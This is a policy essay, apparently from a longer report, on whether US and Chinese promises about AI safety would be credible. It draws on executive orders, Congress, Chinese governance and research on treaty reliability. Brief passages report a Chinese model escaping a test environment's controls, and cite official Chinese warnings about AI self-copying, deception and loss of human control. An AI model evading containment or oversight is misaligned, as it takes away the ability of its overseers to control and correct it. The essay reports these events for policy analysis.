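American AI policy has changed even faster at home than in agreements abroad. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required companies training the largest models to tell the government about them and share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes this as removing "overreaching and harmful" policies. By contrast, the National AI Initiative Act, which Congress passed at the end of Trump's first term, is still in the US Code, as Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* shows. The Act mostly coordinates research, so later presidents have had little reason to oppose it.

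The US AI Safety Institute kept its testing role under the next president, but its purpose changed. The Biden administration created it in 2023 to test advanced models, and in 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to theirs. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on national security and American competitiveness. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. Chinese officials may find it harder to see CAISI as a neutral partner for exchanging test methods.

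Policy also changed direction within Trump's second term. In May 2026 the White House planned a signing ceremony for an order inviting companies to give the government early access to their models. Trump called off the ceremony, telling reporters he did not want to endanger the American lead over China, according to Fortune (2026). Less than two weeks later he signed a revised order. It keeps voluntary early access for models with advanced hacking abilities but forbids interpreting this as a licensing or clearance requirement, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The order also includes a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and classified tests of what models can do, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*.

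On 29 September, four days after the White House announced the incident channel with China, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

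As of late 2026, no federal rule written for frontier models appears to require a laboratory to obtain a license, submit a model for testing or report an accident, though ordinary laws on hacking and exports still apply. Some states have gone further, including California, which passed a law in 2025 requiring large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. In December 2025, however, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

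The US government has promised China a channel for incidents, but American companies may have no federal duty to report those incidents to the US government.

### Could a president make companies keep a promise to China?

A president can't create legal duties for a private company just by making a promise to another country. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled in *Medellín v. Texas* that President George W. Bush could not order Texas to obey an international court's judgment, although a treaty required the United States to comply. Congress had not passed a law to carry out that obligation, and the president could not use a memorandum in place of one. A fact sheet about a dialogue on AI would be a much weaker basis for an order than a treaty.

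But if Congress has already provided the authority, a president can do a great deal, including making a private company bear part of the cost of a deal with a hostile government. In January 1981 the United States settled the Iran hostage crisis through an executive agreement that ended American companies' lawsuits against Iran and sent their claims to an international tribunal. Dames & Moore, an engineering company that said Iran owed it about $3.4 million, challenged the agreement. The Supreme Court upheld it, partly because Congress had given the president emergency powers over foreign property and had long accepted settlements of this kind.

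Of the AI promises, a duty to report incidents would probably be the easiest to impose. Biden based his reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government collect information from industry, although Congress has to renew much of it periodically. A president could also write reporting into government contracts. A limit on training would be much harder to impose, because it would stop a company from using its own computers for lawful research. It would probably need a new law. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court blocked President Truman from seizing steel mills because Congress had not authorized it.

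Presidents also have informal power over companies that depend on their goodwill, as Nvidia's agreement to share its revenue from China showed. Trump could probably persuade most of the six signatories to report serious incidents. But they would keep reporting only as long as the president cared about the promise, and a company that thought it was losing the race might stop sooner.

### Congress as anchor and spoiler

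Congress can make a policy last longer than a president can. The Taiwan Relations Act has guided American arms sales to Taiwan since 1979, under presidents who sometimes wanted more freedom to bargain with Beijing. If Congress required AI laboratories to report incidents and told a federal office to pass some of the reports to China, the next president could not cancel those requirements by executive order.

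At present, though, Congress is more interested in limiting what a president can offer China. It usually does this through the annual defense bill, because it has passed one every year for more than half a century and presidents are reluctant to veto it. In July 2026 the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). That month Beijing denounced a plan to add three export control measures to the bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

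The most important of the three is the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar Nvidia and other companies from selling China chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add the measures to the defense bill on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The negotiated text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 8 December and includes that act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, which covers chipmaking machines. Congress was expected to pass the bill within days, according to *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026).

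If the bill becomes law, the ban on the best chips will be more credible, because China will have less reason to hope that Trump will trade it away, as he did with the ban on the H20. But unless the law lets him waive the ban, he will not be able to credibly offer those chips in a larger AI deal in return for inspections or a limit on training. Beijing has already seen with satellite launches how long Congress can keep a restriction in place.

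Congress can also obstruct the talks themselves. The Wolf Amendment, part of yearly spending laws since 2011, restricts NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which now helps set AI policy. Neither may use its funds for bilateral cooperation with China without specific permission from Congress or, in later versions, a certification that the activity poses no risk of transferring sensitive technology.

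The Obama administration tested the restriction almost immediately. In May 2011 the science office spent about $3,500 on talks with Chinese officials in Washington. Congress's auditors concluded that the spending was illegal, while the Justice Department argued that Congress could not restrict the president's diplomacy in this way. No court settled the question. The amendment allows exceptions, and in 2023 NASA used one so that American scientists could apply to study rocks from a Chinese Moon mission. The Treasury leads the AI dialogue, which avoids most of this problem, but a Congress that disliked the dialogue could extend the restriction to the Treasury.

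### The science agreement that lasted

Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed an agreement on cooperation in science and technology on 31 January 1979, and it has survived nearly every change of American president since. It was an executive agreement, so the Senate never voted on it. Presidents of both parties, including Trump in 2018, renewed it, usually for five years at a time. It had what Nyarko considers the less durable form, but it lasted longer than many treaties, which supports Koremenos's point about renewal.

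The agreement was easy to keep because it committed neither side to much. It set general terms for joint projects between government agencies on subjects such as influenza, earthquakes and air pollution. Agencies could continue the projects they found useful and let the rest end. Scientists in both countries gained from the arrangement, so they had reason to defend it.

By 2023 many members of Congress believed that China had used cooperation under the US-China Science and Technology Agreement to acquire American technology. The Biden administration extended the agreement for only six months at a time while it negotiated new terms, then let it lapse in August 2024. On 13 December 2024, five weeks before Trump took office, the two governments signed a revised version for five years, backdated to August. It covers only basic research and adds rules on researchers' safety, sharing data and settling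 disputes. Trump does not appear to have ended it.

Negotiators saved the agreement by removing the subjects most likely to cause a dispute, including critical and emerging technologies such as AI. As a result, the two governments cannot use their most durable channel for scientific cooperation to work on AI safety.

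## Can China's leadership bind itself?

No court, opposition party or free press in China can hold the leadership to its promises or expose a breach. Xi Jinping will probably keep his promises as long as he finds them useful, and foreigners may be slow to notice if he stops. However, he has led China since 2012, and no election there could bring an opponent of an AI deal to power, whereas an American president's promise may not survive the next election.

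### One leader and no referee

Xi became head of the Communist Party in November 2012. In 2018 the national legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency, his other main post. He could begin a fourth term as Party leader at the congress due in autumn 2027. In the repeated game described earlier, his continued rule keeps the chance of a political exit on the Chinese side low for now. But Xi is 73 and has named no successor, so nobody can say who would inherit his promises, or when.

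A leader who stays in power can also change his mind. Xi defended China's strict COVID-19 controls for almost three years, and then his government dropped most of them within weeks in December 2022.

Chinese law does little to prevent this. A 2023 law on foreign relations commits China to carrying out its treaties in good faith, but it also puts foreign policy under the leadership of the Party, which controls the courts. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, China promised that Hong Kong would keep its own system and freedoms for 50 years after 1997. In 2017, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman described the treaty as a historical document with no practical significance. In 2020, Beijing imposed a security law on the city. Britain said this broke the treaty, and Beijing replied that Hong Kong was an internal matter.

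China has sometimes accepted rulings from international bodies. In 2014 the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against Chinese limits on rare-earth exports, and China removed its quotas and export duties the next year. But in 2016 China rejected an international tribunal's ruling on the South China Sea. Beijing would probably see a limit on frontier AI as closer to that case, which concerned territory and security, than to a trade dispute. The United States has also weakened the WTO's ability to settle disputes, by blocking appointments to its appeals body until the body could no longer hear cases.

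### Who carries out a Chinese promise?

Even if Xi means to keep a promise, many other people have to carry it out.

| Who | Role in an AI promise | How it could depart from the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Party leadership | Decides what China promises, through commissions that Xi chairs | Change its mind without announcing it |
| Ministries | Negotiate, write rules and license exports | Interpret the promise narrowly, or leave it to one another |
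| Military | Runs its own AI programs and answers to the Party, not the cabinet | Keep the diplomats who made the promise uninformed |
| Provinces and cities | Enforce many rules and support local AI companies | Protect a local company from inspectors |
| Companies | Train and run the models | Conceal a training run or an incident |

Several Chinese agencies are involved in AI policy. The commerce ministry announced the first session of the dialogue, the foreign ministry referred a question about it to "the responsible department", and the Cyberspace Administration of China regulates AI models. The Cyberspace Administration is also the office of a Party commission that Xi chairs, so it may have more influence than its title suggests.

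China's military can surprise its civilian leaders. In January 2011 it flew a new stealth fighter for the first time, hours before US Defense Secretary Robert Gates met President Hu Jintao. Gates said afterward that the Chinese civilians in the room seemed not to have known about the flight. Xi controls the military more tightly than Hu did, partly by purging its leaders. His control makes open defiance less likely, but the purges also remove the people foreign governments deal with. Li Shangfu, who refused to meet his American counterpart in June 2023, lost his post as defense minister that October.

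The best example of a failure below the national leadership comes from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. China had agreed to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. In 2019 scientists using measurements from South Korea and Japan traced a large part of an unexpected rise in emissions to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Factories there were evidently making or using the gas illegally. Beijing sent inspectors, and emissions soon fell.

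Nothing suggests that China's leaders wanted this breach, and they acted after foreigners found it. In the same provinces, local officials also underreported smog and disabled air monitors until the central government sent its own inspection teams. Foreign instruments can detect CFC-11 because it drifts across borders, but they couldn't detect a secret training run in this way. Beijing might have to find the offender itself, and it would have less reason to look if the offender were a leading Chinese AI company.

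### Do Chinese leaders pay for breaking their word?

Chinese leaders can't lose an election over a broken promise, but they may still face audience costs, meaning political damage at home for backing down. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that street protests can create audience costs because an anti-foreign crowd may turn on the government, and suppressing it is politically damaging too. Beijing can therefore allow a protest to show that giving in would hurt it at home, or stop one to show that it is willing to accept political damage for better relations.

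Weiss compares two crises with the United States. Chinese authorities let students protest outside American diplomatic buildings after the embassy bombing in 1999, but forbade it after the collision near Hainan in 2001. Weiss told The Diplomat (*Jessica Chen Weiss*, 2014) that this ban helped reassure Washington while the two sides negotiated the release of the American crew. Weiss's later book covers dozens of protests between 1985 and 2012, including some that the authorities prevented, and draws on more than 170 interviews, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2014).

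The signal is hard to interpret, however. The police control protests more strictly in Beijing and Shanghai than elsewhere, so a lack of protests in the capital may not mean much. Participants can also be cynical. One activist told Weiss that "the government uses us when it suits their purpose." Nationalists also seem unlikely to protest if Beijing fails to report an AI incident to Washington. They would be more likely to object if Beijing let American inspectors into a Chinese data center, so the threat of protest would discourage Beijing from making a deal rather than from breaking one.

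Surveys test the idea more directly. *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime* (Li 2018) reports experiments that Li and Dingding Chen ran with 5,375 Chinese adults in 2014 and 2015. In the first two rounds, participants read about one country invading another. In some versions China stayed out, and in others it threatened to intervene or sent forces, then backed down. The design copied an earlier American experiment, so the results can be compared.

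| What the government did before backing down | Rise in disapproval in China (percentage points) | Rise in disapproval in the United States (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Made a verbal threat | 12 | 16 |
| Displayed its forces | 7.5 | 16 |
| Used force without casualties | 6.8 | 23 |
| Used force and suffered casualties | 13 | 32 |

Each number compares backing down with staying out. Chinese participants objected to empty threats almost as much as Americans did. But the American public became much angrier the further its government went before backing down, while the Chinese public did not.

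The third round is closer to an AI agreement because it involved a promise to cooperate. In its scenarios, China promised troops for a United Nations peacekeeping mission, then either never sent them or withdrew them halfway. Disapproval was 8.7 points higher than when China had promised nothing. Of the critics who gave reasons, 62% were worried about China's reputation. When Li and Chen asked all the round's participants about national reputation, 78% said countries must keep their promises. A few disagreed, including one who wrote that the United States "is still powerful even after breaking its commitment".

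Chinese leaders may be able to avoid much of the public disapproval of backing down by giving a good reason for it. *Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston 2018) describes a 2015 survey experiment in China about a hypothetical conflict with Japan. The experiment measured approval of a leader who made concessions, then tested how five ways of making them changed that approval. Approval rose when the leader promised economic sanctions instead of force, appealed to China's peaceful identity, mentioned the harm war would do to China's development or accepted United Nations mediation. It fell only when the leader gave in to American military threats, and it fell most among nationalists and hawks.

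This makes an AI deal easier to reach but harder to keep. Beijing could present a limit on AI as proof of its peaceful character, but it could also justify leaving the deal by saying the limit was holding back China's development. The result on American threats is a reason for caution about putting maximum pressure on Beijing, although export controls are not military threats and the public may react to them differently.

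Public reaction also depends on how leaders word their statements. Another pair of experiments, in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, found that Chinese citizens disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat to use force, but approved of vague threats that came to nothing. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found that leaders who denounce a foreign provocation face more disapproval if they then fail to act tough. So if Beijing called the next American chip rule a provocation, it might find it harder to continue the AI dialogue as before.

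All these experiments told people what their government had done. But state media would be unlikely to report a secret breach of an AI agreement, and censors could remove foreign reports of it. More than half of the critics in Li's first round said they would express disapproval by forwarding posts online, which works only if censors leave the posts up. The participants were also younger, better educated and more urban than the general population. Chinese leaders probably face some audience costs, but mainly for open retreats on subjects the public already follows.

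The promises on AI are hardly of that kind. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post (jacquesthibs, 2026), reports that Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". This supports the earlier press report of "minimum guardrails", but China's short account of the meeting adds little detail. Chinese audiences never heard Xi make the promise, so breaking it would not disappoint them.

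### What China's AI rules show

China's domestic rules are better evidence of what the state can do, because they already bind Chinese companies. Generative AI rules that took effect in August 2023 require a company to assess its model's security and register with the Cyberspace Administration before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. By March 2025 the agency had registered 346 services. During a campaign against AI misuse that year, regulators took action against more than 3,500 AI products.

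A government that can do this could probably also make its companies report serious incidents, which the US government does not appear to require of American companies. But Chinese regulators tend to enforce rules in campaigns, strictly for a few months and then less so, and they have focused mostly on content. A 2024 technical standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, many of them political. The standard mentions that models might one day deceive people or copy themselves, but it sets no similar test for either.

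The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore train a very capable model for its own research without registering it, and a limit on frontier AI would have to cover such models.

Regulators have begun to look beyond content. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) reports that developers must improve their ability to detect and block improper behavior, and that users should have the final say over an agent's decisions. Chinese standards allow developers to hire outside assessors, but the government has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies. In August a senior foreign ministry official said China was speeding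 up research on a broader AI law.

### Company pledges and a safety institute

Chinese companies have also made safety promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu, now also called Z.ai, joined American and European companies in promising that by February 2025 they would publish plans for managing severe risks. Zhipu and some Western signatories missed the deadline. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to maintain safety teams, test their models for dangerous weaknesses and be more open about the results.

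It is hard to tell how well they have kept these promises, because most of them publish little about their tests. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, gave Zhipu and DeepSeek an F in its safety index. The highest grade, for Anthropic, was only a C+. The index gives credit for published policies, which are more common in the United States, so the two F grades are better evidence that the companies disclose little than that they are reckless.

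The later evidence is mixed. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. American models have done similar things, but here foreign testers found the problem. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) notes that DeepSeek's chief executive and a co-founder of Z.ai have recently spoken publicly about safety evaluation and responsible release. Yet jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", a step toward the self-improving AI that many safety researchers fear most.

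China's counterpart to the American and British testing institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which its founders presented in Paris in February 2025. It is a network of universities and research institutes, including Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its members do serious safety research, and it gives foreign institutes someone to talk to. But unlike CAISI, it is not a government office, and it can't order a company to hand over a model. If the US and Chinese governments want to exchange test results, Beijing will have to decide who can represent it.

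### Two readings of Chinese intentions

On the pessimistic reading, Beijing sees limits on AI as a trap. McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, points out in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. The strategists also believe that the Soviet Union's concessions to Washington contributed to its decline.

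McGuire expects Beijing to treat any limit on its AI as arms control, and thinks it wants talks mainly to get American technology and close an eight-month gap. McGuire says the Americans sent technical experts to Geneva in 2024, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. McGuire adds that China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which was followed within a year by the first US–Soviet hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

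The word "struggle" is weak evidence by itself, since the Party uses it for everything from diplomacy to fighting pollution. The underlying argument is more serious, and it applies beyond China. A country that is behind has good reason to suspect rules that would keep it there, and some American strategists are just as suspicious of treaties that restrict the United States. McGuire's reading fits China's missile record fairly well but its nuclear restraint less well. China's choice of delegates in Geneva is also ambiguous, because the chip controls were a real grievance and one cautious meeting is a small sample.

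On the other reading, Chinese leaders are worried about losing control of AI and would accept some limits for their own sake. In September 2024 a safety framework issued under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance said nobody could rule out that future AI would acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version warned of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a third version warns that AI development may begin to accelerate itself.

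The concern has since reached the top of the Party. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi devoted one of the four main parts of his speech to safety. Xiao reports that he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said AI must always be under human control. On 16 November the Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

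These texts carry some weight because they address Chinese officials as well as foreigners, and Party members read *Qiushi* for guidance. But the *Qiushi* article does not call for slower development, and some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. Other Chinese statements focus on different concerns. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos threaten China's infrastructure. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column, argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. Chinese policymakers mostly regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

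Both readings can be true. China's leaders may fear losing control of AI and also suspect that Washington would use a safety agreement to keep China behind. If so, they would welcome an incident channel and exchanges on testing, which require China to give up little, but resist limits on computing power until China had caught up. Beijing's conduct so far is consistent with this, and Xiao admits that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue.

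A rule that burdens Chinese companies would be stronger evidence of concern than another speech. For example, Beijing could require its laboratories to pass a test for loss of control before releasing their most capable models, or even using them internally. As of early December 2026, neither China nor the United States appears to have such a rule.

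## Does a country's past record predict what it will do next?

Research by political scientists suggests that a country's past conduct helps predict mainly whether it will keep similar promises in similar circumstances, and that its general reputation is a much weaker guide. This research dates back to at least the 1970s and mostly covers military threats and alliances. Critics in both countries rely on the broader assumption that a government that broke its word once will probably do so again. American critics of a deal with China point to its missile exports, and Chinese critics of a deal with the United States point to arms sales to Taiwan.

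### The case against reputation

Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) argues that a reputation for standing firm is not worth fighting for. Mercer studied three crises before the First World War, two over Morocco and one over Bosnia, and explained them with the idea from psychology that people tend to attribute unwelcome behavior to character and welcome behavior to circumstances. When a country backs down, its opponent welcomes this and concludes that the country had no choice, so the country does not get a reputation for weakness.

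Mercer was writing about threats, but the same habit could distort how governments interpret promises. Washington would take a Chinese breach as proof of bad faith and Chinese compliance as proof that American pressure worked, and Beijing would interpret American behavior the same way. Kan's view that China accepted limits on its exports under pressure may well be right, but Mercer's theory also predicts that an American observer would hold it.

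Leaders worry about their own reputations. In 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson was sure that American credibility was at stake in Korea. In an article quoted in *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line* (Appel, 2013), Mercer found that such fears were often mistaken.

Daryl Press of Dartmouth College studied whether backing down makes a country's later threats less believable. In *The Credibility of Power*, Press (2004) found that German leaders in the 1930s judged British and French threats by the military balance rather than by earlier retreats. They believed the threats while the balance favored Britain and France, and dismissed them once it favored Germany. Press also studied the Cold War crises over Berlin and Cuba. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, yet American officials kept taking his threats seriously. Press concludes that if a country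 has the power to carry out a threat and an interest in doing so, the threat "will be believed even if the country has bluffed in the past" (quoted in Dartmouth Now's *Quoted*, 2014).

On this view, observers should judge a promise on AI by what each government would gain by breaking it today. The 2015 decline in Chinese hacking fits this well, since it followed the threat of sanctions rather than any sign that Beijing had become more trustworthy.

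### What happens after a country backs down

*Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) makes two objections to Press's argument. The first is that governments can't observe a rival's interests directly, so they infer them partly from its past behavior. The second is that Press looked for evidence of reputation at the wrong time, because leaders in a crisis have already drawn their conclusions from the past and concentrate on new information, such as troop movements.

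Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 shows a government using a rival's past record to predict what it would do. Before the invasion, Argentina's foreign minister concluded from Britain's conduct over Suez and Rhodesia that the British would not fight for a colony. A study of the crisis that followed would have missed this reasoning because it came before the crisis began. Britain did fight, so the case also shows that a government can study a rival's record carefully and still get the prediction wrong.

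For a broader test, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used a list of 2,332 military incidents between countries from 1816 to 2001, ranging from threats to wars. They gave a country a bad score of 1 in the year after it yielded without using force, and reduced the score by 0.1 each year until it reached zero. They estimated how likely other countries were to start a new dispute with that country, controlling for military strength, distance, alliances, democracy and its number of recent disputes.

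A country that had backed down the year before was more than twice as likely to face a challenge as one that had not backed down for ten years. Countries that had no part in the earlier dispute also seemed to learn from it, but they were only about 60% more likely to challenge the country that had backed down. Military victory had the opposite effect, as a country without one in the past ten years was 50% more likely to face a challenge than one that had won the year before.

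Backing down over territory made a new territorial challenge more than fifteen times as likely, while backing down over other issues had no clear effect on territorial challenges. A change of leader made no measurable difference.

These are large effects on a small risk, since most pairs of countries have no dispute in most years. Countries that back down may differ from others in ways the model doesn't account for, but the result held when Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo compared each pair of countries only with itself over time. More importantly, they measured whether others challenged a country again, not whether it backed down again. Their study is therefore good evidence that governments act on each other's records, but only indirect evidence that those records predict conduct.

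It is unclear how far a reputation for honesty or reliability carries over from one subject to another. Research on alliances suggests that such reputations matter. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo write in War on the Rocks that countries that keep their alliance commitments attract more partners and get better terms. Downs and Jones argue that all but the newest states have several reputations, which would explain why a government might trust a rival on trade and distrust it on arms.

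*How International Reputation Matters* finds that states are more willing to ally with a country that broke its word in hard times, when many others were doing the same, than with one that broke its word in easy times.

A broken promise is weaker evidence that a government is unreliable when it happens in hard times, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer thinks a government is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. In easy times, a reliable government breaks 10% of its promises and an unreliable one breaks 50%, so one breach raises the chance that the government is unreliable from 50% to 83%. If the rates in hard times are 60% and 80%, the same breach raises it only to 57%. China's failure to meet its Phase One purchase targets during the pandemic is closer to the hard-times case.

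### How often do allies keep their word?

Alliances are a better comparison for AI agreements than threats are, because alliances are promises. Early studies found that allies joined each other's wars only about a quarter of the time. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000), Brett Ashley Leeds and two colleagues objected that many treaties did not require allies to join every war. Some promised only neutrality or consultation, and others applied only to a particular enemy or region. They compared states' actions with each treaty's terms and found that states kept 74.5% of the promises tested by war between 1816 and 1944. Leeds's *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) also puts the rate at about 75%.

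*Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann 2018) extended the data to 2003 and found a much lower rate of 50%. States kept 66% of tested promises before 1945 but only 22% afterward. The rate also varied widely by type of promise. States kept 78% of promises to stay neutral, but only 41% of promises to defend an ally and 37% of promises not to attack each other.

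The same data count the United States as keeping none of its alliance promises after 1945, which is hard to reconcile with the survival of most of its alliances. Storm (2023) explains this result in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a report for the Norwegian Defense Research Establishment. After Storm set aside cases in which the United States had no duty to act, five remained. Two of them come from the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras, because the United States had promised to defend both.

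Another case is the 1958 crisis in which China shelled islands held by Taiwan. The United States sent warships and helped Taiwan supply the islands, but did not join the fighting. The data count this as a broken promise because an ally is counted as helping only if it joins the war and either commits at least 1,000 troops or suffers at least 100 battle deaths. The treaty only required each side to "act to meet the common danger" in line with its constitution.

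The count also leaves out alliances that deter an attack. Wars tested only 19% of the alliances active between 1945 and 2003, compared with 53% in the earlier period. Enemies are also more likely to attack a country whose allies look unreliable. The 22% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often governments keep their promises in general.

### Do elections make a country less reliable?

Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued in 2004 that democracies may be less reliable allies than other states because elections and shifting majorities can bring in leaders who do not value their predecessors' promises. They found that democracies were less likely to help an ally at war. Storm reports in a footnote that Gartzke and Gleditsch cite an unpublished estimate that allies of all kinds intervened 52% of the time between 1816 and 1991.

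*Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* (Nieman and Gibler, 2023) attributes such differences to geography. Many democracies are in peaceful regions such as Western Europe, so events rarely test their promises. After accounting for how dangerous a country's surroundings are, Nieman and Gibler find that democracies are as reliable as other governments. Allies of every kind are more likely to break their word when keeping it is risky. For example, France abandoned Czechoslovakia in 1938, although both were democracies.

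A change in who supports the government may matter more than elections themselves. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) studied alliances between pairs of countries from 1919 to 2001. In nondemocracies, governments were more likely to end an alliance early after a leader came to power with the support of different social groups. Such changes had no effect in democracies, although *Measuring change in source of leader support* (Mattes, Leeds and Matsumura, 2016) shows that they happen more often there.

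This suggests that China's next succession could endanger its promises if it brings a different coalition to power, but a successor from within the Party might rely on much the same supporters as Xi. The result for democracies is more reassuring than America's record with its rivals. The United States left the ABM Treaty and the Iran deal after the White House changed parties. Arms deals with hostile governments have often lacked the bipartisan support that American alliances have usually had, and an AI deal with China would probably be more like the arms deals.

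### Do promises change behavior or only reveal it?

Downs and colleagues warned that governments mostly promise what they would have done anyway. The best-known attempt to measure this concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. A country that accepts the article promises not to restrict ordinary international payments, such as those for imports.

In *International Law and State Behavior*, Simmons (2000) used data on up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted the article had restrictions in 26% of yearly observations, compared with 76% for those that had not. After controlling for economic conditions and other measurable differences, Simmons estimated that accepting the article made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions.

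Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that this is like judging a drug by comparing people who chose to take it with people who did not. The IMF encouraged countries to sign once they had removed their restrictions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in the years just before signing. Von Stein also suspected that motives nobody can measure, such as a belief in open markets, made governments more likely both to sign and to comply. Allowing for such motives reduced the estimated effect to about 13 points.

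Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that most of this reduction did not come from the correction for hidden motives. When they removed that correction but kept von Stein's other modeling choices, the estimate rose only from about 13 points to 16, so the correction accounts for about 3 of the 14 points between the two studies. Much of the rest came from differences in how the studies handled the time since a country's last restrictions. When Simmons and Hopkins compared signers with similar countries that had not signed, they found an effect close to the original 27 points.

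They also argue that a treaty can attract willing governments and still restrain them later, when they are tempted to break it. A government may even change its policy early because it wants to sign. By this reasoning, the 2015 hacking agreement might partly explain the decline that came before it, although the threat of sanctions is a simpler explanation.

The size of the treaty's effect remains uncertain. In Simmons and Hopkins's replication of von Stein's model, the margin of error on the 13-point estimate includes zero. But predicting a government's conduct doesn't require settling that dispute. If only willing governments make a promise, the promise still shows which ones are willing. This works only if something keeps the others out, as the IMF's pressure to remove restrictions first did, and the AI dialogue has no such filter.

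### The record side by side

The agreements in the table differ in how precise they were, how easily others could detect a breach, how much a breach would hurt the country responsible, and how much domestic support they had.

| Promise | How specific | Could others see a breach? | Penalty | Support at home | How it fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: missile exports (1992, 1994) | Low, then higher | Yes, through US intelligence | Sanctions, applied late | Weak. Exporters profited | China delivered missiles within a year, and later help was disputed |
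| China: nuclear exports (1996–97) | High | Partly | Loss of nuclear trade | Strong, as China's interests changed | The government has largely kept it for almost 30 years |
| China: missile assistance (2000) | Fairly high | Partly | Sanctions on companies | Weak. Little enforcement | Companies kept supplying parts |
| Both: commercial hacking (2015) | Medium | Rarely | Threat of sanctions | Mixed. It suited Xi's army reform | Hacking stayed low for about two years, but China probably broke the promise |
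| China: Phase One purchases (2020) | Very high | Yes | Tariffs | Weak. Beijing wanted other suppliers | China bought about 57–60% of the target in two years |
| Both: trade truces (2025–26) | High on tariffs, low on much else | Yes, for tariffs | Renewed tariffs and export limits | Strong from both leaders | Still in place after about 19 months, despite disputes |
| Both: hotlines and military talks (from 1998) | Low on answering calls | Yes | None | Mixed. Beijing used contact as leverage | Contact failed in several crises but always resumed |
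| Both: science cooperation (1979) | Low | Mostly | Loss of joint projects | Strong, then weaker in Congress | It has lasted almost 48 years, with a narrower scope since 2024 |
| US: arms sales to Taiwan (1982) | Medium | Yes | Worse relations | Weak in Congress | The ceiling lasted about ten years |
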